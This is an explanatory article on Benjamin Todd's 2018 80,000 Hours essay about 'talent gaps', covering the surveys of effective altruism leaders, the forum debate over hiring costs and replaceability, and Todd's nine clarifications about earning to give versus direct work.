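# Benjamin Todd's 2018 article "Think twice before talking about 'talent gaps'"

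## What 80,000 Hours meant by "talent-constrained"

Benjamin Todd had popularized the claim that the world's most pressing problems were more short of talented people than of money. Many readers had concluded that able people would easily find work on those problems. Todd tried to correct nine misconceptions about the claim in *Think twice before talking about 'talent gaps'*, an article published by 80,000 Hours in November 2018.

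80,000 Hours is a British nonprofit that researches which careers do the most good and advises people on choosing one. Its name refers to the number of hours in a working life. Todd and the philosopher William MacAskill founded it in Oxford in 2011, and Todd ran it for its first ten years. It developed within effective altruism (EA), a movement that tries to use evidence and reasoning to do as much good as possible with money and careers.

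People in the movement have long debated two ways of using a career. Someone who is earning to give takes a better-paid job to donate much of the extra income, typically 20–50% of total salary according to 80,000 Hours' *Earning to give*. Someone in direct work works on a problem themselves, in research, policy, operations or a nonprofit. The organisation's standard example of earning to give is Jeff Kaufman, who was a software engineer at Google. An engineer earning $250,000 who gave away half could pay almost two nonprofit chief executives at $65,000 each. In 2022 Kaufman left Google to work on detecting pandemics early, and he now expects to do most of his good that way.

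In its first years 80,000 Hours led its marketing with earning to give, and journalists liked the idea so much that the organisation became closely associated with it. By July 2015 the staff wanted to correct that impression. MacAskill published a straw poll of four team members, who said that between 10% and 20% of altruistic graduates should aim to earn to give in the long term (80,000 Hours, 2015). The first reason he gave was that EA organisations generally reported more trouble finding talent than money.

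### The definition

Todd made the full case that November in 80,000 Hours' *Why you should focus more on talent gaps, not funding gaps*. He thought the movement's habit of looking for places to put money was one of its more serious mistakes. GiveWell, the movement's best-known charity evaluator, had begun by asking where donations do the most good, so people looked for funding gaps and found them.

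Todd defined a cause as constrained by a type of talent X when one more paid worker with X would produce much more progress than extra funding equal to that worker's salary. If employers could always hire the right person at the going rate, no cause would meet this definition, because they could use the extra funding to hire that worker. Todd accepted that employers can always turn money into talent at some rate. The definition picks out causes where they do so slowly or at a poor rate, since they may have to pay unusually high salaries or wait years while newcomers train.

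Todd restated the idea for economists in terms of elasticities. The elasticity of output with respect to an input is the percentage by which output rises when the input rises by 1%. A cause is talent-constrained if output is much more elastic with respect to talent X than with respect to the funding needed to pay for X at market rates.

An example with invented numbers shows how the two versions relate. Suppose a research field has ten specialists, each paid $100,000, who together produce 100 units of progress a year. An eleventh specialist, salary included, would add 8 units. With nobody suitable to hire, the field would spend a $100,000 grant on equipment and travel, which would add 1 unit. The field meets Todd's first test because the specialist would add eight times as much as the grant. In the economist's version, the eleventh specialist increases labour by 10% and output by 8%, an elasticity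 of 0.8. The grant equals 10% of the $1 million wage bill and increases output by 1%, an elasticity of 0.1.

Now suppose $400,000 a year would attract an equally good specialist from another industry. Each $100,000 then buys a quarter of a specialist, or 2 units, and the ratio drops to four to one. The field is still short of specialists, though less so. Todd set no threshold for "much more", so whether four to one still counts is a matter of judgement.

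An earlier post on the forum LessWrong, *On the concept of talent constrained organizations*, had already asked why an employer in this position does not raise its offer, and it thanked Todd for comments that inspired it. The post called an organisation talent-constrained if it would rather get one "superstar" than enough new money to hire several people at its current pay. Its possible explanations for why such an organisation does not offer more included bad feeling among existing staff, donors who dislike high charity salaries, and a real absence of suitable people. Todd's own answer was that labour and capital are imperfect substitutes, and that labour comes in many types.

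### The argument of 2015

Much of Todd's case was a forecast. Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker since renamed Coefficient Giving, was then giving away tens of millions of dollars a year and might eventually donate as much as $8 billion. Todd calculated that a fund of that size would earn $400 million a year at a 5% return, and that spending it down over forty years would mean giving away another $200 million a year. He also estimated that donations from people earning to give would rise about tenfold within a couple of years, since many of them had only just started lucrative careers. He knew of nothing that would expand direct work as quickly.

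The first half of the forecast held up reasonably well. That same month, Holden Karnofsky, who led Open Philanthropy, explained in GiveWell's *Should the Open Philanthropy Project be recommending more/larger grants?* that Open Philanthropy hoped to influence hundreds of millions of dollars a year. It had held back on grants so that it could first choose its focus areas and hire staff, an example of staffing lagging behind funding. In *Our Progress in 2016 and Plans for 2017*, Open Philanthropy expected to keep recommending more than $100 million a year.

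The tenfold rise looks too optimistic. In 80,000 Hours' *What are the most important talent gaps in the effective altruism community?* (2017), 22 donors who were earning to give expected their combined donations to grow from $11.1 million a year to $38.7 million in five years, about three and a half times as much. These were mostly the larger donors to charities that build the movement itself, so the figure may not hold for other donors. Many of those charities had been growing by more than 50% a year, and 80,000 Hours warned that they could run short of money without new donors.

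Todd also gave reasons to expect the imbalance to last. Money is fungible, so any donor can fill a funding gap once somebody identifies it, but a team whose members trust one another takes years to build. In a footnote that he marked as especially uncertain, he added an argument from the principal-agent problem, the difficulty of getting good work from someone who does not share your aims and whose work you cannot easily check. His example was paying computer scientists who have no interest in the risks of artificial intelligence to research them. The questions are poorly defined and progress is hard to see from day to day, so the researchers would struggle to guess what the funder wanted. A funder will therefore start with the few people who share its values. Once they all have jobs, it must either give up on work that is hard to monitor or pay far more to keep everyone's incentives aligned.

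If this is right, caring about the problem is part of the skill in short supply, and a gifted researcher who doesn't care does little to relieve the shortage. The argument also implies that money should still work well where anyone can check the results, such as whether a charity has handed out malaria nets.

AI safety, the effort to prevent advanced AI systems from causing serious harm, was one of Todd's main examples. Two university centres, the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford and the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in Cambridge, had recently won large grants and might not fill all their posts. Elon Musk had given $10 million through the Future of Life Institute, and Open Philanthropy had added $1 million, which it estimated was enough to fund the remaining good proposals. Todd knew of other funders, including billionaires, who wanted to pay for safety research but did not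 think enough able people were available. He expected higher salaries to help little, because the skills took many years to acquire and few people were interested. He also reported that some funders doubted anyone could make progress on the problem and were waiting for a demonstration. That obstacle is different from a shortage of applicants, but Todd thought talented researchers could remove it too.

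Todd made an exception for anyone who thought that giving cash to very poor people was the best available option. They should regard money as the main constraint, because cash transfers could absorb huge sums. He also made an exception for farm animal advocacy. Jon Bockman of Animal Charity Evaluators had told him that vegan advocacy groups had plenty of keen volunteers but too little money to employ them. Todd thought the field could still use potential leaders and innovators, and that talent might become the main constraint if meat substitutes turned out to be the better approach.

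### Specific skills, and less earning to give

The X in the article's definition stands for one type of talent. Todd wrote that each gap calls for particular skills and that only a fraction of people could fill it, a point he would have to labour in 2018. His list of what EA organisations wanted was also fairly specific: people who knew the policy world, AI safety researchers, managers, and operations staff who could handle finance and administration. He added "with an effective altruist mindset" to each.

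But he put the remark about fractions among the counter-arguments, as a reason why a community finds it harder to organise around talent than around money, not as a warning to job seekers. The practical advice, "less earning to give and more direct work", came later and was much easier to remember.

That advice was partly a reply to *Peter Hurford thinks that a large proportion of people should earn to give long term* (2015), which responded to MacAskill's straw poll. Hurford suggested that at least 50% of the movement, and perhaps 80%, should earn to give. One of his arguments began with the Against Malaria Foundation, which had two full-time staff and could use about $5 million more that year, or $2.5 million per employee. One survey found that the average person earning to give donated $9,500 a year, so it would take 263 donors to provide $2.5 million. Hurford admitted that most new direct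 workers would create far less room for donations than that.

80,000 Hours replied to Hurford that the Against Malaria Foundation was a selected example, since GiveWell recommends it precisely because it is constrained by funding. The same arithmetic applied to GiveWell itself, or to the Future of Humanity Institute, implies that most people should do direct work. This is a fair reply, but the same objection applies to 80,000 Hours' own examples, because any ratio for the movement as a whole depends on which organisations one counts. Todd called the question of who should earn to give difficult and still very uncertain. He continued to recommend earning to give for people well suited to a very high-earning job, people unsure which cause to support, and people already doing well at it.

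### Asking the leaders

Todd had suggested measuring the shortage by asking the leaders of a cause how they would trade extra funding against potential hires. 80,000 Hours did this three times in the next three years, and people kept repeating the claim because of the answers.

The first survey, in August 2016, covered 16 organisations. 80,000 Hours' *What skills are effective altruist organisations short of?* (2017) reported an average answer of 2.1 on a scale from 1 (constrained by talent) to 5 (constrained by funding). Twelve organisations also estimated the donation that would make up for not having hired their most recent recruit. The median was $307,000, but the question did not make clear whether the donation was single or annual, and 80,000 Hours later widened the estimate to a range of $77,000 to $307,000. Management teams were spending about as much time on fundraising as on hiring,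 which is odd if hiring was the bigger problem. 80,000 Hours wondered whether organisations were neglecting recruitment or did not believe the right candidates existed.

In August 2017, 80,000 Hours surveyed 38 people, mostly at a meeting of EA leaders in Oakland, California. Their ratings, weighted by organisation size, were 2.5 out of 4 for talent constraint and 1.2 for funding constraint. 80,000 Hours also asked how much more good they could do over three years with additional resources. The weighted answers were 28% more with twice the funding and 49% more with twice the quality-adjusted pool of applicants. One respondent, asked what they might do with more money to attract staff, guessed that a 50% rise in salaries would boost hiring by about 10%.

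The third survey, 80,000 Hours' *What skills or experience are most needed within professional effective altruism* (2018), was fresh in readers' minds when Todd wrote his clarification. 37 people responded and 18 did not. Respondents rated their organisations 2.8 out of 4 for talent constraint and 1.5 for funding constraint. The question that drew most attention was about a "typical recent Senior/Junior hire". It asked how much money the respondent would want immediately to make up for that person doing no work, there or anywhere else, over the following three years. The 2017 version had instead asked respondents to imagine that the person had not been available to hire for a further three years.

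| Compensation for losing a recent hire for three years | Senior, 2017 (n=24) | Senior, 2018 (n=27) | Junior, 2017 (n=23) | Junior, 2018 (n=26) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10th percentile | $500,000 | $380,000 | $30,000 | $60,000 |
| Median | $1,000,000 | $3,000,000 | $250,000 | $450,000 |
| Average | $8,200,000 | $7,400,000 | $1,300,000 | $1,050,000 |
| 90th percentile | $19,000,000 | $20,000,000 | $1,000,000 | $3,210,000 |

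The survey report described the two years' answers as very similar. That is true of the averages, but the median for a senior hire tripled. With so few respondents, and about a fiftyfold difference between the 10th and 90th percentiles in 2018, a median can move that much without any underlying change. Nine of the 27 respondents valued a senior hire at $10 million or more.

80,000 Hours listed many weaknesses in the survey. Respondents had answered hard questions quickly, often from the gut, and some had probably seen the previous year's results. Some considered only the benefit to their own organisation, when 80,000 Hours wanted to know the benefit to the world. Respondents also had not allowed for what the employee, or the donor's money, could otherwise have achieved, which inflated the figures. Finally, the question was about people the organisation had already found and trained. The value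 of looking for the next one could be quite a bit lower, and critics took up this difference that autumn.

The survey was meant to include at least one person from every organisation with full-time staff that committed effective altruists had founded, along with some community leaders working elsewhere. Four respondents came from Open Philanthropy, three from 80,000 Hours itself, and one each from DeepMind, OpenAI and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Ten respondents worked on the long-term future, eight on research into priorities and similar questions, seven on building the movement, four on animal welfare and two on poverty. The main sample left out every charity that GiveWell or Animal Charity Evaluators recommended.

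A small supplementary survey reached staff at some of the animal and poverty organisations. The six who answered the question about hires gave median values of $275,000 for a senior person and $37,500 for a junior one, roughly a tenth of the main survey's figures. Yet the nine who rated their constraints put talent above funding, at 3.6 against 2.6 on a scale of 1 to 5. So few answers are weak evidence, but they suggest that the multimillion-dollar valuations were limited to one well-funded part of the movement, while more of the movement felt a milder shortage of people.

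Respondents to the main survey also said which kinds of talent were lacking. Operations and management came top among organisations' own needs, with 20 votes each, and generalist researchers had 19. Philosophers had two votes, and web developers, whom seven of the 16 organisations had wanted in 2016, had six. The authors wrote that the jobs behind the large dollar figures were not for most people, and that employers valued a good hire so highly because the right attitude, skills and experience were rare. They also told readers who were unsure of their chances that there was "huge value in finding out", and invited them, at both the top and bottom of the page, to get in touch about working at one of the organisations surveyed.

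## Why a valuable recent hire did not mean an open job

On 9 October 2018, *Survey of EA org leaders* summarised 80,000 Hours' latest survey results on the EA Forum, effective altruism's main online discussion site. Leaders estimated that losing a recent hire would cost their organisation hundreds of thousands of dollars for a junior person and millions for a senior one. Readers found this hard to reconcile with what they saw. The same organisations were hiring slowly, perhaps 30 to 50 people between them in the past year, and turning away candidates who looked qualified. Peter Hurford called this the "EA talent paradox".

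Hurford was then hiring for Rethink Priorities, a research organisation. He had no trouble finding junior staff and was turning down senior applicants he would have loved to hire. He lacked money and management capacity, meaning the number of new staff an organisation can train, supervise and come to trust in a given time. He also worried that growing too fast would harm the team's culture. He would not have given up hundreds of thousands of dollars for a good hire, and he wondered whether he was less picky than other employers or wrong about his applicants. Someone replied that he should perhaps be pickier, because potential hires differ so much in their likely impact. Hurford agreed that they differ, but said he had still rejected a few people who would have been hugely valuable even after accounting for all the costs.

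Jon Behar of The Life You Can Save, which promotes charities that fight extreme poverty, later reported that his organisation was also overwhelmingly constrained by money. Neither organisation worked mainly on the long-term future, so their experience fits the much lower valuations in the survey's small supplementary sample.

Another commenter was more worried about job seekers. Applications to EA organisations had risen sharply in number and quality, while only a few dozen roles came up each year. People who had aimed their careers at these organisations because of the talk of "talent constraints" were finding they had few prospects, even if they were very able. The commenter saw plenty of valuable work elsewhere, but thought the movement knew too little about it to direct people there.

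### The reply of 12 October

80,000 Hours (2018) replied three days after the survey post, in *Many EA orgs say they place a lot of financial value*. It accepted that the survey answers might be wrong. Its main explanation, which Todd restated in his November article, was that leaders had given the ex post value of a hire, meaning the value of someone they had already found, trained and learned to trust. An organisation deciding whether to recruit needs the ex ante value, which is what it can expect to gain by starting a search for someone new.

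An employee who has settled in well can be worth far more than a search for another one. Suppose, with invented numbers, that such a junior employee is worth $450,000 over three years. Finding and training a new one takes senior staff time that would otherwise produce $150,000, and only half of new hires work out. If the other half contribute nothing, a new hire is worth $225,000 on average, so the search gains $75,000. If the senior staff time could produce $250,000 elsewhere, the search loses $25,000. A manager could truthfully report $450,000 in a survey and still decide not to advertise.

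80,000 Hours gave several reasons why hiring places a large burden on organisations. Only senior staff can do much of the selecting and training, which takes time from work such as making grants or meeting government officials. Even in well-run projects, a substantial fraction of hires leave early and are a net loss to the organisation. One disgruntled employee can undo the work of several good ones. New staff usually need long supervision before anyone trusts them with high-stakes tasks. Some of the organisations also held unusual moral views, so they could not rely on common sense to keep a new colleague aligned with the team, and they turned away people who looked suitable on paper.

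80,000 Hours hired slowly, as Y Combinator, a programme for start-up companies, had advised. An organisation that limits its growth has a fixed number of places each year. With 20 staff and a 20% limit on annual growth, for example, it has four places, so if 30 excellent people apply, it rejects 26. It still benefits a great deal if the best four are better, so a leader can want stronger applicants without having room to hire more people. A donation does not quickly create a fifth place, because new staff need the attention of people who are already busy.

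In the reply, 80,000 Hours also pointed out that an organisation that can't think of a good use for more money will demand a huge donation in exchange for losing anyone useful. Respondents could have imagined passing the money on to another charity, but 80,000 Hours expected that many had not. Some of the large figures may therefore reflect how little the organisation wanted more money, rather than how valuable the employee was.

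The article advised job seekers to treat these jobs as worth aiming for despite a high risk of failure, to test their chances without much time or effort, and to keep a solid back-up plan. 80,000 Hours admitted that its articles had not stressed this enough. It also planned to point more readers to larger employers that can hire many people at once, such as government agencies and established foundations. That would get around the shortage of places, though one commenter feared that people who badly wanted to work at an EA organisation would see a government job as failure and drift away from the movement.

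### Whether "talent" was the right word

Hurford agreed with most of the reply but thought the real problem was the messaging, because publishing very large figures alongside general talk of talent gaps encouraged people to train for these particular jobs. He suggested asking leaders about future hires instead. The staff member who wrote the survey question explained that people can judge a current colleague more reliably than they can remember or forecast the value of an unknown one, but conceded that the framing was probably a mistake, because the two values differ far more than most readers realized.

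A commenter called Joel objected to these organisations calling themselves talent-constrained when they could not use the talent on offer, since an organisation that could not use more money would hardly call itself funding-constrained. Joel preferred "hiring bottleneck" or "organizational capacity bottleneck" because "talent bottleneck" suggests too few applicants.

The criticism applies even under Todd's own 2015 definition, which is based on how much one more worker would add. Another junior researcher may add very little if nobody has time to supervise them, while an experienced manager might add a great deal. An organisation can therefore be short of one kind of worker and have too many of another.

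A long comment on 14 October divided the jobs in much this way. For senior roles in organisations concerned with the long-term future, "talent-constrained" meant roughly what an ordinary reader would suppose, that the organisations wanted everyone who cleared the bar. But the bar was very high, even for able members of the movement. A candidate might need to be ready to run a research group, or have a track record in a specialist subject. Such people add little to managers' workload, either because they manage others or because they need little training.

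Junior roles had broader criteria and needed much more supervision. Even a senior person training new staff full-time could not handle dozens of them. Organisations might still gain a lot from a slightly better top candidate, but many good applicants would miss out. The commenter imagined a 23-year-old management consultant called Alice who hears that EA organisations need good people, gives up a promising career, and ends up applying year after year. To prevent this, employers could describe exactly whom they would always hire, and publish the number of applicants per place for all other roles.

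This division explains how Hurford and the surveyed leaders could both be at least partly right. It less clearly explains the median of $450,000 for a junior hire, which depends on how much better the person hired was than the next applicant. Todd believed this gap was often large. Another reader asked whether the movement should pay for new organisations to absorb all the spare talent. Todd replied that absorbing people was sometimes the main difficulty, but that many roles needed a very unusual set of skills and the best candidate could be far better than the second best.

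80,000 Hours told Joel that it was already preparing a post on whether to phase out "talent gap" and similar expressions. When Todd's article appeared in November, 80,000 Hours introduced it as a partial follow-up to the October reply.

### Subtracting the managers' time

The reply had said that the survey figures were most relevant to someone choosing between a job offer and earning to give. AGB, a commenter with recruiting experience outside the movement, questioned this. When an employer makes an offer, it has only assessed the candidate. It still has to train them, build trust and take the risk of a bad fit, none of which is necessary if the candidate earns to give instead.

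The reply's author guessed that employers had paid about half the costs by then, and added that hiring costs also reduce the value of donations meant for new staff. AGB answered that extra donations need not go to new staff. An organisation can use them to raise salaries, advertise, or make grants to others.

Todd then offered a simple model in which an organisation spends $1 million a year and produces $10 million worth of value. A new hire who adds $1 million raises its output by 10%. That is good, but senior managers may have even better things to do than hiring, so the organisation hires few people. Todd thought that, in this model, a hire could also do more good in the job than by earning to give, since each hire generates $1 million worth of value.

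AGB objected that $1 million is a gross figure. If every candidate for the post decided to earn to give instead, the world would not be $1 million worse off, because the managers who would have recruited and trained the new person could do other work. If that work was worth more than $1 million, as Todd's explanation for slow hiring implied, filling the post would do net harm. If the organisation was balancing its hiring correctly against its other work, one more hire would be worth roughly nothing on net.

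Todd agreed that costly hiring was a reason to favour earning to give. But he thought subtracting opportunity costs could be confusing, because once you subtract all of them, every action except the best has a value of zero or less. He preferred to rank the things senior staff could do. AGB replied that the calculation subtracted only one opportunity cost, the managers' time, and gave an example in which a new hire would generate $1 million and an internal project using the same senior time would generate $950,000. Hiring is worth $50,000 more, but it also takes up the applicant's career, which the internal project does not. An applicant who could otherwise donate $200,000 should therefore keep donating, even though the hire would generate $1 million.

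This seems right as accounting, but how far it undermines the survey depends on what the leaders had already subtracted from their figures. In a later comment, Todd accepted that they had left out the effort of finding a new person, and that an applicant should use a lower number. He guessed that a search took one month of senior time, worth about five months of a junior employee's. Over the three years in the survey question, that would reduce the value of a junior hire by 5/36, or about 14%.

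Todd treated the cost of managing someone after they start differently, maintaining that a sensible leader would already have allowed for it. If an employee raises $1 million, earns $100,000, and takes up management time that could have raised $800,000, the leader should ask for $100,000 in compensation for losing them. Leaders who forgot about the management time would ask for $900,000, nine times the correct figure. Todd expected that most leaders had tried to include it. AGB doubted this, having found that leaders tended to lower inflated numbers only when pressed.

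A few months later, 80,000 Hours' position was closer to AGB's. *Why do some organisations say their recent hires are worth so much?* (2019) defines the value of a hire as the extra impact minus salary, management time and any other costs, and warns that respondents could easily have forgotten the management time. Its general advice is not to rely on the figures when making career decisions.

The same article used an example to show how management costs magnify the differences between candidates. Each new hire takes up management time worth $100,000 a year:

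| Candidate | Output per year | Value after management time |
|---|---|---|
| A | $150,000 | $50,000 |
| B | $110,000 | $10,000 |
| C | $100,000 | $0 |

A produces only 36% more than B but is worth five times as much to the employer. C would do two-thirds as much work as A but is not worth hiring. An employer with these costs could value A highly and reject C without inconsistency, even though C might reasonably feel well qualified for the job.

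### What happens to the runner-up

The good A does by applying still differs from A's value to the employer, because it depends on replaceability, meaning who would fill the job if A did not take it and what that person would do if A did. AGB explained the problem on 24 October with another pair of candidates. A would generate $500,000 a year for an organisation after all costs, and B $400,000. If A gets the job and B's ability then goes unused, the world is only $100,000 a year better off. A should take the job if the alternative is donating $50,000, but not if it is donating $150,000.

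Now suppose that B finds other work worth almost $400,000. A's decision to take the first job frees B to do that work. A's contribution is therefore the $100,000 gained by hiring A over B, plus whatever B achieves elsewhere, which comes to almost $500,000. The employer should give up no more than $100,000 to attract A, since it could have hired B, but the movement as a whole should be willing to give up almost $500,000. An organisation and a careers adviser could therefore value the same applicant differently even if they agree on the facts.

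AGB thought people in the movement usually assumed that B would find something nearly as good, and AGB had once found this credible. By October 2018, AGB thought B was more than 50% likely to either spend a significant time unemployed or stay in an ordinary job and donate a fairly modest amount. If the chance were exactly 50% and those outcomes were worth nothing, A's expected contribution would be about $300,000, which is well below the figure usually assumed but still three times the pessimistic one.

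Even $300,000 may be too high if B's next job is one that somebody else would have filled. B then displaces C, C displaces D, and eventually someone is left without a job. If the number of jobs is fixed, the total gain is the difference between A and that last person. AGB made the same point about the pool of junior applicants, where another person adds only their advantage over the marginal applicant already there. AGB had private information suggesting that the pool was of high quality, which would make that advantage small.

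Hurford agreed. He said people had first counted only a worker's advantage over the next candidate, then switched to counting the worker's full value, and might now have to return most of the way to the first approach. His own recent hiring supported this, as Rethink Priorities had been overwhelmed with good applicants and had to reject many even though it was expanding as fast as it responsibly could. Neither he nor AGB had figures for the whole market, and Hurford hoped to use the movement's 2019 community survey to measure unemployment and underemployment.

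### Encouraging people to apply

Todd still thought it would be very useful for more people to consider these roles. A commenter named Denise asked how much better the top hire would be if an organisation doubled its applicant pool, and whether that gain would outweigh the value lost. Applications could take months, and the strongest candidates gave up the most because they got furthest. Rejection might also drive people out of the movement and shrink future applicant pools.

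Nobody supplied a figure, but as a rough guide, if ability follows a normal distribution, the best of 50 random applicants will on average be about 2.25 standard deviations above the mean, and the best of 100 about 2.5. That is a modest gain for 50 more applications. It could still be worth having if output rises very steeply at the top of the ability range, as Todd believed, or if the additional applicants are better than average.

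Todd had some evidence that they might be. 80,000 Hours knew of people who had not applied because they assumed the competition was too strong, and who did very well once an employer found them. It knew of many others who almost didn't apply but got the job. He suspected that organisations were still missing a lot of great candidates. These cases show that self-doubt is a poor guide to who should apply, but an adviser is more likely to hear about such successes than about people who applied with its encouragement and then gave up.

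One applicant had found most of their rejections useful, particularly when the process included a research proposal or a sample of real work. But they pointed out that a larger pool would mostly add people who are rejected early, when they learn least. Todd accepted that there was a trade-off and said the right balance seemed really hard to find. He liked a suggestion from another commenter, Khorton, that more people should consider each job but fewer should apply, which would require employers to say much more clearly who they were looking for.

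## The nine clarifications, one by one

80,000 Hours published Todd's article on 12 November 2018. Its original subtitle was "If you're 'tool constrained' it really matters which tool", followed by a mention of eight other ways the term "talent gap" confuses people. Todd accepted that the organisation was partly to blame for the confusion and called the list rough.

### Specific skills instead of talent

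The first of the nine points is that a field rarely lacks talent in general. It lacks people with particular skills, and Todd thought it nearly always clearer to name them. His example was work on shaping the development of AI, where 80,000 Hours saw a severe shortage of four kinds of people:

- machine learning researchers, especially any who could do field-defining work, who understand AI safety and take an interest in it
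- operations staff who could run an academic institute or a nonprofit of under 50 people, and who understand the long-term issues
- strategy and policy researchers who can do "disentanglement research", which means working out what the questions are in a field with no settled methods
- people with the expertise and standing to hold influential government posts, who also know the subject and are dedicated to it

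Three of the four profiles combine a professional skill with an interest in the long-term effects of AI, so few people fit them. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one able graduate in ten could do machine learning research, one in ten of those could do it at the highest level, and one in twenty of those cared about safety, so that only one able graduate in 2,000 would fit.

This is why Todd thought a talent gap may be evidence that most people cannot help to fill it. Posts that require a narrower profile are harder to fill, so they tend to be the ones that stay empty. The term "talent-constrained" instead suggests that any able person can contribute, and that anyone who fails to get a job lacks ability.

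The inference is weaker when a shortage has some other cause. At the end of the article, Todd attributed the shortage to the large funders who had entered these fields since 2014, whose money created jobs faster than people could prepare for them. Such a shortage can ease as people learn the skills, and it is poor evidence about whether a particular student could learn them.

The employers' answers also fit the first point less well than one would expect. In the 2018 survey, leaders said that hiring decisions depended most often on general mental ability, fit with the team and good judgement, and 80,000 Hours was surprised that specific skills mattered less. The year before, the most requested skill was a mixture of good judgement, wide knowledge and a sense of what is important, which 80,000 Hours admitted was frustratingly vague and close to asking for "really smart people". Employers may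 choose based on general ability among applicants who already have the specific skills, but neither survey tested this.

Todd wanted people to stop asking whether a field lacked talent or money, and to look for its bottleneck, the resource it most needs in order to make progress. He listed eight categories:

| Bottleneck | What the field needs more of |
|---|---|
| Funding | Donations or fundraising |
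| Insights | New ideas about how to solve the problem |
| Awareness and support | People who know and care about the issue, especially influential ones |
| Political capital | Political power that someone can use on the issue |
| Coordination | Cooperation between the people and groups already involved |
| Community building | Ways to find others who want to work on the issue |
| Logistics and operations | Ability to deliver programmes at scale |
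| Leadership and management | Ability to form concrete plans and carry them out with existing resources |

These were only a starting point, and Todd hoped people would go on to profiles as exact as the four for AI.

*The career and the community* (2019) objected that readers could misunderstand "skills-constrained" as badly as they had misunderstood "talent-constrained". People often have influence because of their career capital, which includes contacts and credentials as well as skills. The post's example was Jason Matheny's team at CSET, a new centre for technology policy in Washington, whose networks and knowledge of American politics seemed just as important as their skills. Someone who had heard only about a "skill gap" might neglect these other kinds of career capital. Todd's article does mention career capital, in its fourth AI profile, but readers had remembered the 2015 slogan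 and forgotten its qualifications, and could easily do so again.

### The definition Todd kept

Todd kept one definition of "talent-constrained", which 80,000 Hours and other organisations sometimes used. Under this definition, an organisation is talent-constrained if someone who could take a reasonably important job there would typically contribute more to it by taking the job than by earning to give. He advised people who meant this to say it in full.

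The 2015 definition compared a worker with extra funding equal to that worker's salary. The new one compares the worker with what that person could donate instead, so the result depends on what candidates can earn elsewhere. In a footnote, Todd explained why the new comparison can mislead. Suppose one organisation needs a chief operating officer and another needs a community organiser. Both hires would add the same value, and neither organisation is very short of money. The figures below are invented, with each extra $2,500 buying either organisation one unit of progress.

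| | Chief operating officer | Community organiser |
|---|---|---|
| Progress if hired, per year | 100 units | 100 units |
| Salary available elsewhere | $400,000 | $50,000 |
| Likely donation from that salary | $200,000 | $5,000 |
| Progress the donation would buy | 80 units | 2 units |
| Value of working relative to donating | 1.25 times | 50 times |

The second organisation looks far more talent-constrained only because organisers earn little elsewhere. The 2015 test handles this case better. If both jobs pay $75,000, a grant of that size buys 30 units at either organisation, so each hire is worth a little over three times as much as the grant.

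Jon Behar thought the definition could easily confuse people. In May 2019 he used ordinary labour economics to analyse the movement's hiring problems, and proposed calling an organisation talent-constrained when it cannot reasonably easily hire the people it needs "despite offering competitive compensation". He argued that this definition is simple, works for any role, cause or country, and matches what most people take the phrase to mean.

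Under Behar's test, the first employer in the example should look at its pay, since $75,000 does not compete with $400,000. The second already pays more than organisers earn elsewhere, so if it still can't find one, it is short of talent. The test helps an employer decide what to try first, but it is less helpful to someone choosing a career, who wants to know whether their work or their donations would do more good. "Competitive" is also ambiguous, because a charity's pay may match that of other charities and still be far below that of private firms.

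### Shortages of several things at once

Todd's second point was that skill bottlenecks are a matter of degree. Most fields could use more of many things, and a donation usually still helps a field that mainly needs people. He wanted anyone who might suit a job that needs scarce skills to consider it seriously ahead of earning to give. But he did not want to imply that earning to give had a low impact or was the wrong choice for most people, and he admitted that 80,000 Hours had not worked out how to convey both messages. The word "bottleneck" may make this harder, since it suggests that only one thing limits a field.

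Todd's third point was that being short of skills is not the opposite of being short of money, since an organisation can lack either, both or neither. In the table below, the examples of organisations that lack both or neither are Todd's, and the other two were added as illustrations.

| | Enough money | Too little money |
|---|---|---|
| **Can hire the skills it needs** | A group held back by management capacity, the effort of coordinating its staff, or uncertainty about its plan | A charity with a proven programme and good applicants but few donors |
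| **Cannot hire the skills it needs** | A well-funded research institute that cannot find senior researchers | An organisation with a simple model that could grow quickly, but only with many expensive staff whose skill is rare and hard to measure |

Leaders in the 2018 survey rated the two constraints on separate scales, and many gave low scores to both. 80,000 Hours suggested that these leaders' organisations were already the right size or were short of something else, such as insights or management capacity. Those short of management capacity may still have lacked a skill, since they needed experienced managers.

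Todd also wrote that, other things being equal, more funding makes hiring more of a bottleneck. Behar argued instead that a lack of funding often causes a lack of talent, particularly where pay is low. Both can happen, depending partly on whether employers are willing to spend the money on higher pay. Suppose a charity cannot find a finance director at $60,000 and then receives a grant. Raising the offer to $90,000 may end the shortage, but if the charity creates a second vacancy at $60,000 instead, it will have two posts it cannot fill.

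### Other fields and other employers

Todd's fourth point was that needs also differ between problem areas, which is why he avoided statements about what "the community" lacks. Global health was much more constrained by funding than work on global catastrophic risks, so earning to give was a relatively better choice for someone focused on health. This point helps people who have already chosen a problem, but it doesn't cover how to choose one, which requires weighing each problem's importance against how useful one's own skills or money would be there.

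Fifth, Todd said the shortages were never only at EA organisations. Universities, governments and companies also had high-impact jobs and could absorb far more people. The 2018 survey supports him. Only seven respondents said their own organisation needed more government and policy experts, but 23 said the movement as a whole needed them, more than chose any other skill.

The same survey asked how much Open Philanthropy should pay to add certain people to the movement immediately. The median answer was $2.5 million both for someone able to get an AI-related job as a senior security official in the US government and for someone able to do technical safety research at a leading AI organisation. For a policy researcher at the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, it was $950,000. Only 18 people answered, and 80,000 Hours found the figures difficult to interpret because they depended on what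 each respondent thought Open Philanthropy would otherwise do with the money. The jobs were also very selective, since few of the huge number of people who work for governments and universities become senior security officials.

*The career and the community* suggested why readers had concentrated on EA organisations anyway. The people who gave out advice and money worked at them, so the jobs had high status. Each organisation also had an incentive to encourage as many applications as possible, which made the jobs look more selective and so more prestigious. If this is right, even an accurate article could correct only part of the problem.

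### Scarce skills and hard-to-get jobs

The sixth point summarised the October argument that an organisation can value its recent hires highly and still have higher priorities than recruiting. Todd asked readers to separate the claims that a skill is scarce, that recent hires were worth a lot, and that hiring is the top priority.

His seventh point was that a job can be hard to get even where hiring is the top priority, because the skills needed are usually rare. The development of clean meat, which companies grow from animal cells, seemed to be held back by a shortage of outstanding scientists, but very few people could realistically do that work.

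Todd also wrote that a typical application process accepts 1–10% of applicants, so an employer three times as keen to hire as the average would accept 3–30% and would still reject most applicants. The arithmetic is correct if "three times as keen" means three times as many places for the same number of applicants. But talk of a shortage also attracts applicants. If an employer goes from one place and 100 applicants to three places and 300 applicants, the acceptance rate stays at 1%.

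These are also the odds for a single application. Someone with a 3% chance each time would have a 46% chance of at least one offer from 20 independent applications. With real applications the chance would be lower, because a candidate who lacks what one employer wants probably lacks what similar employers want.

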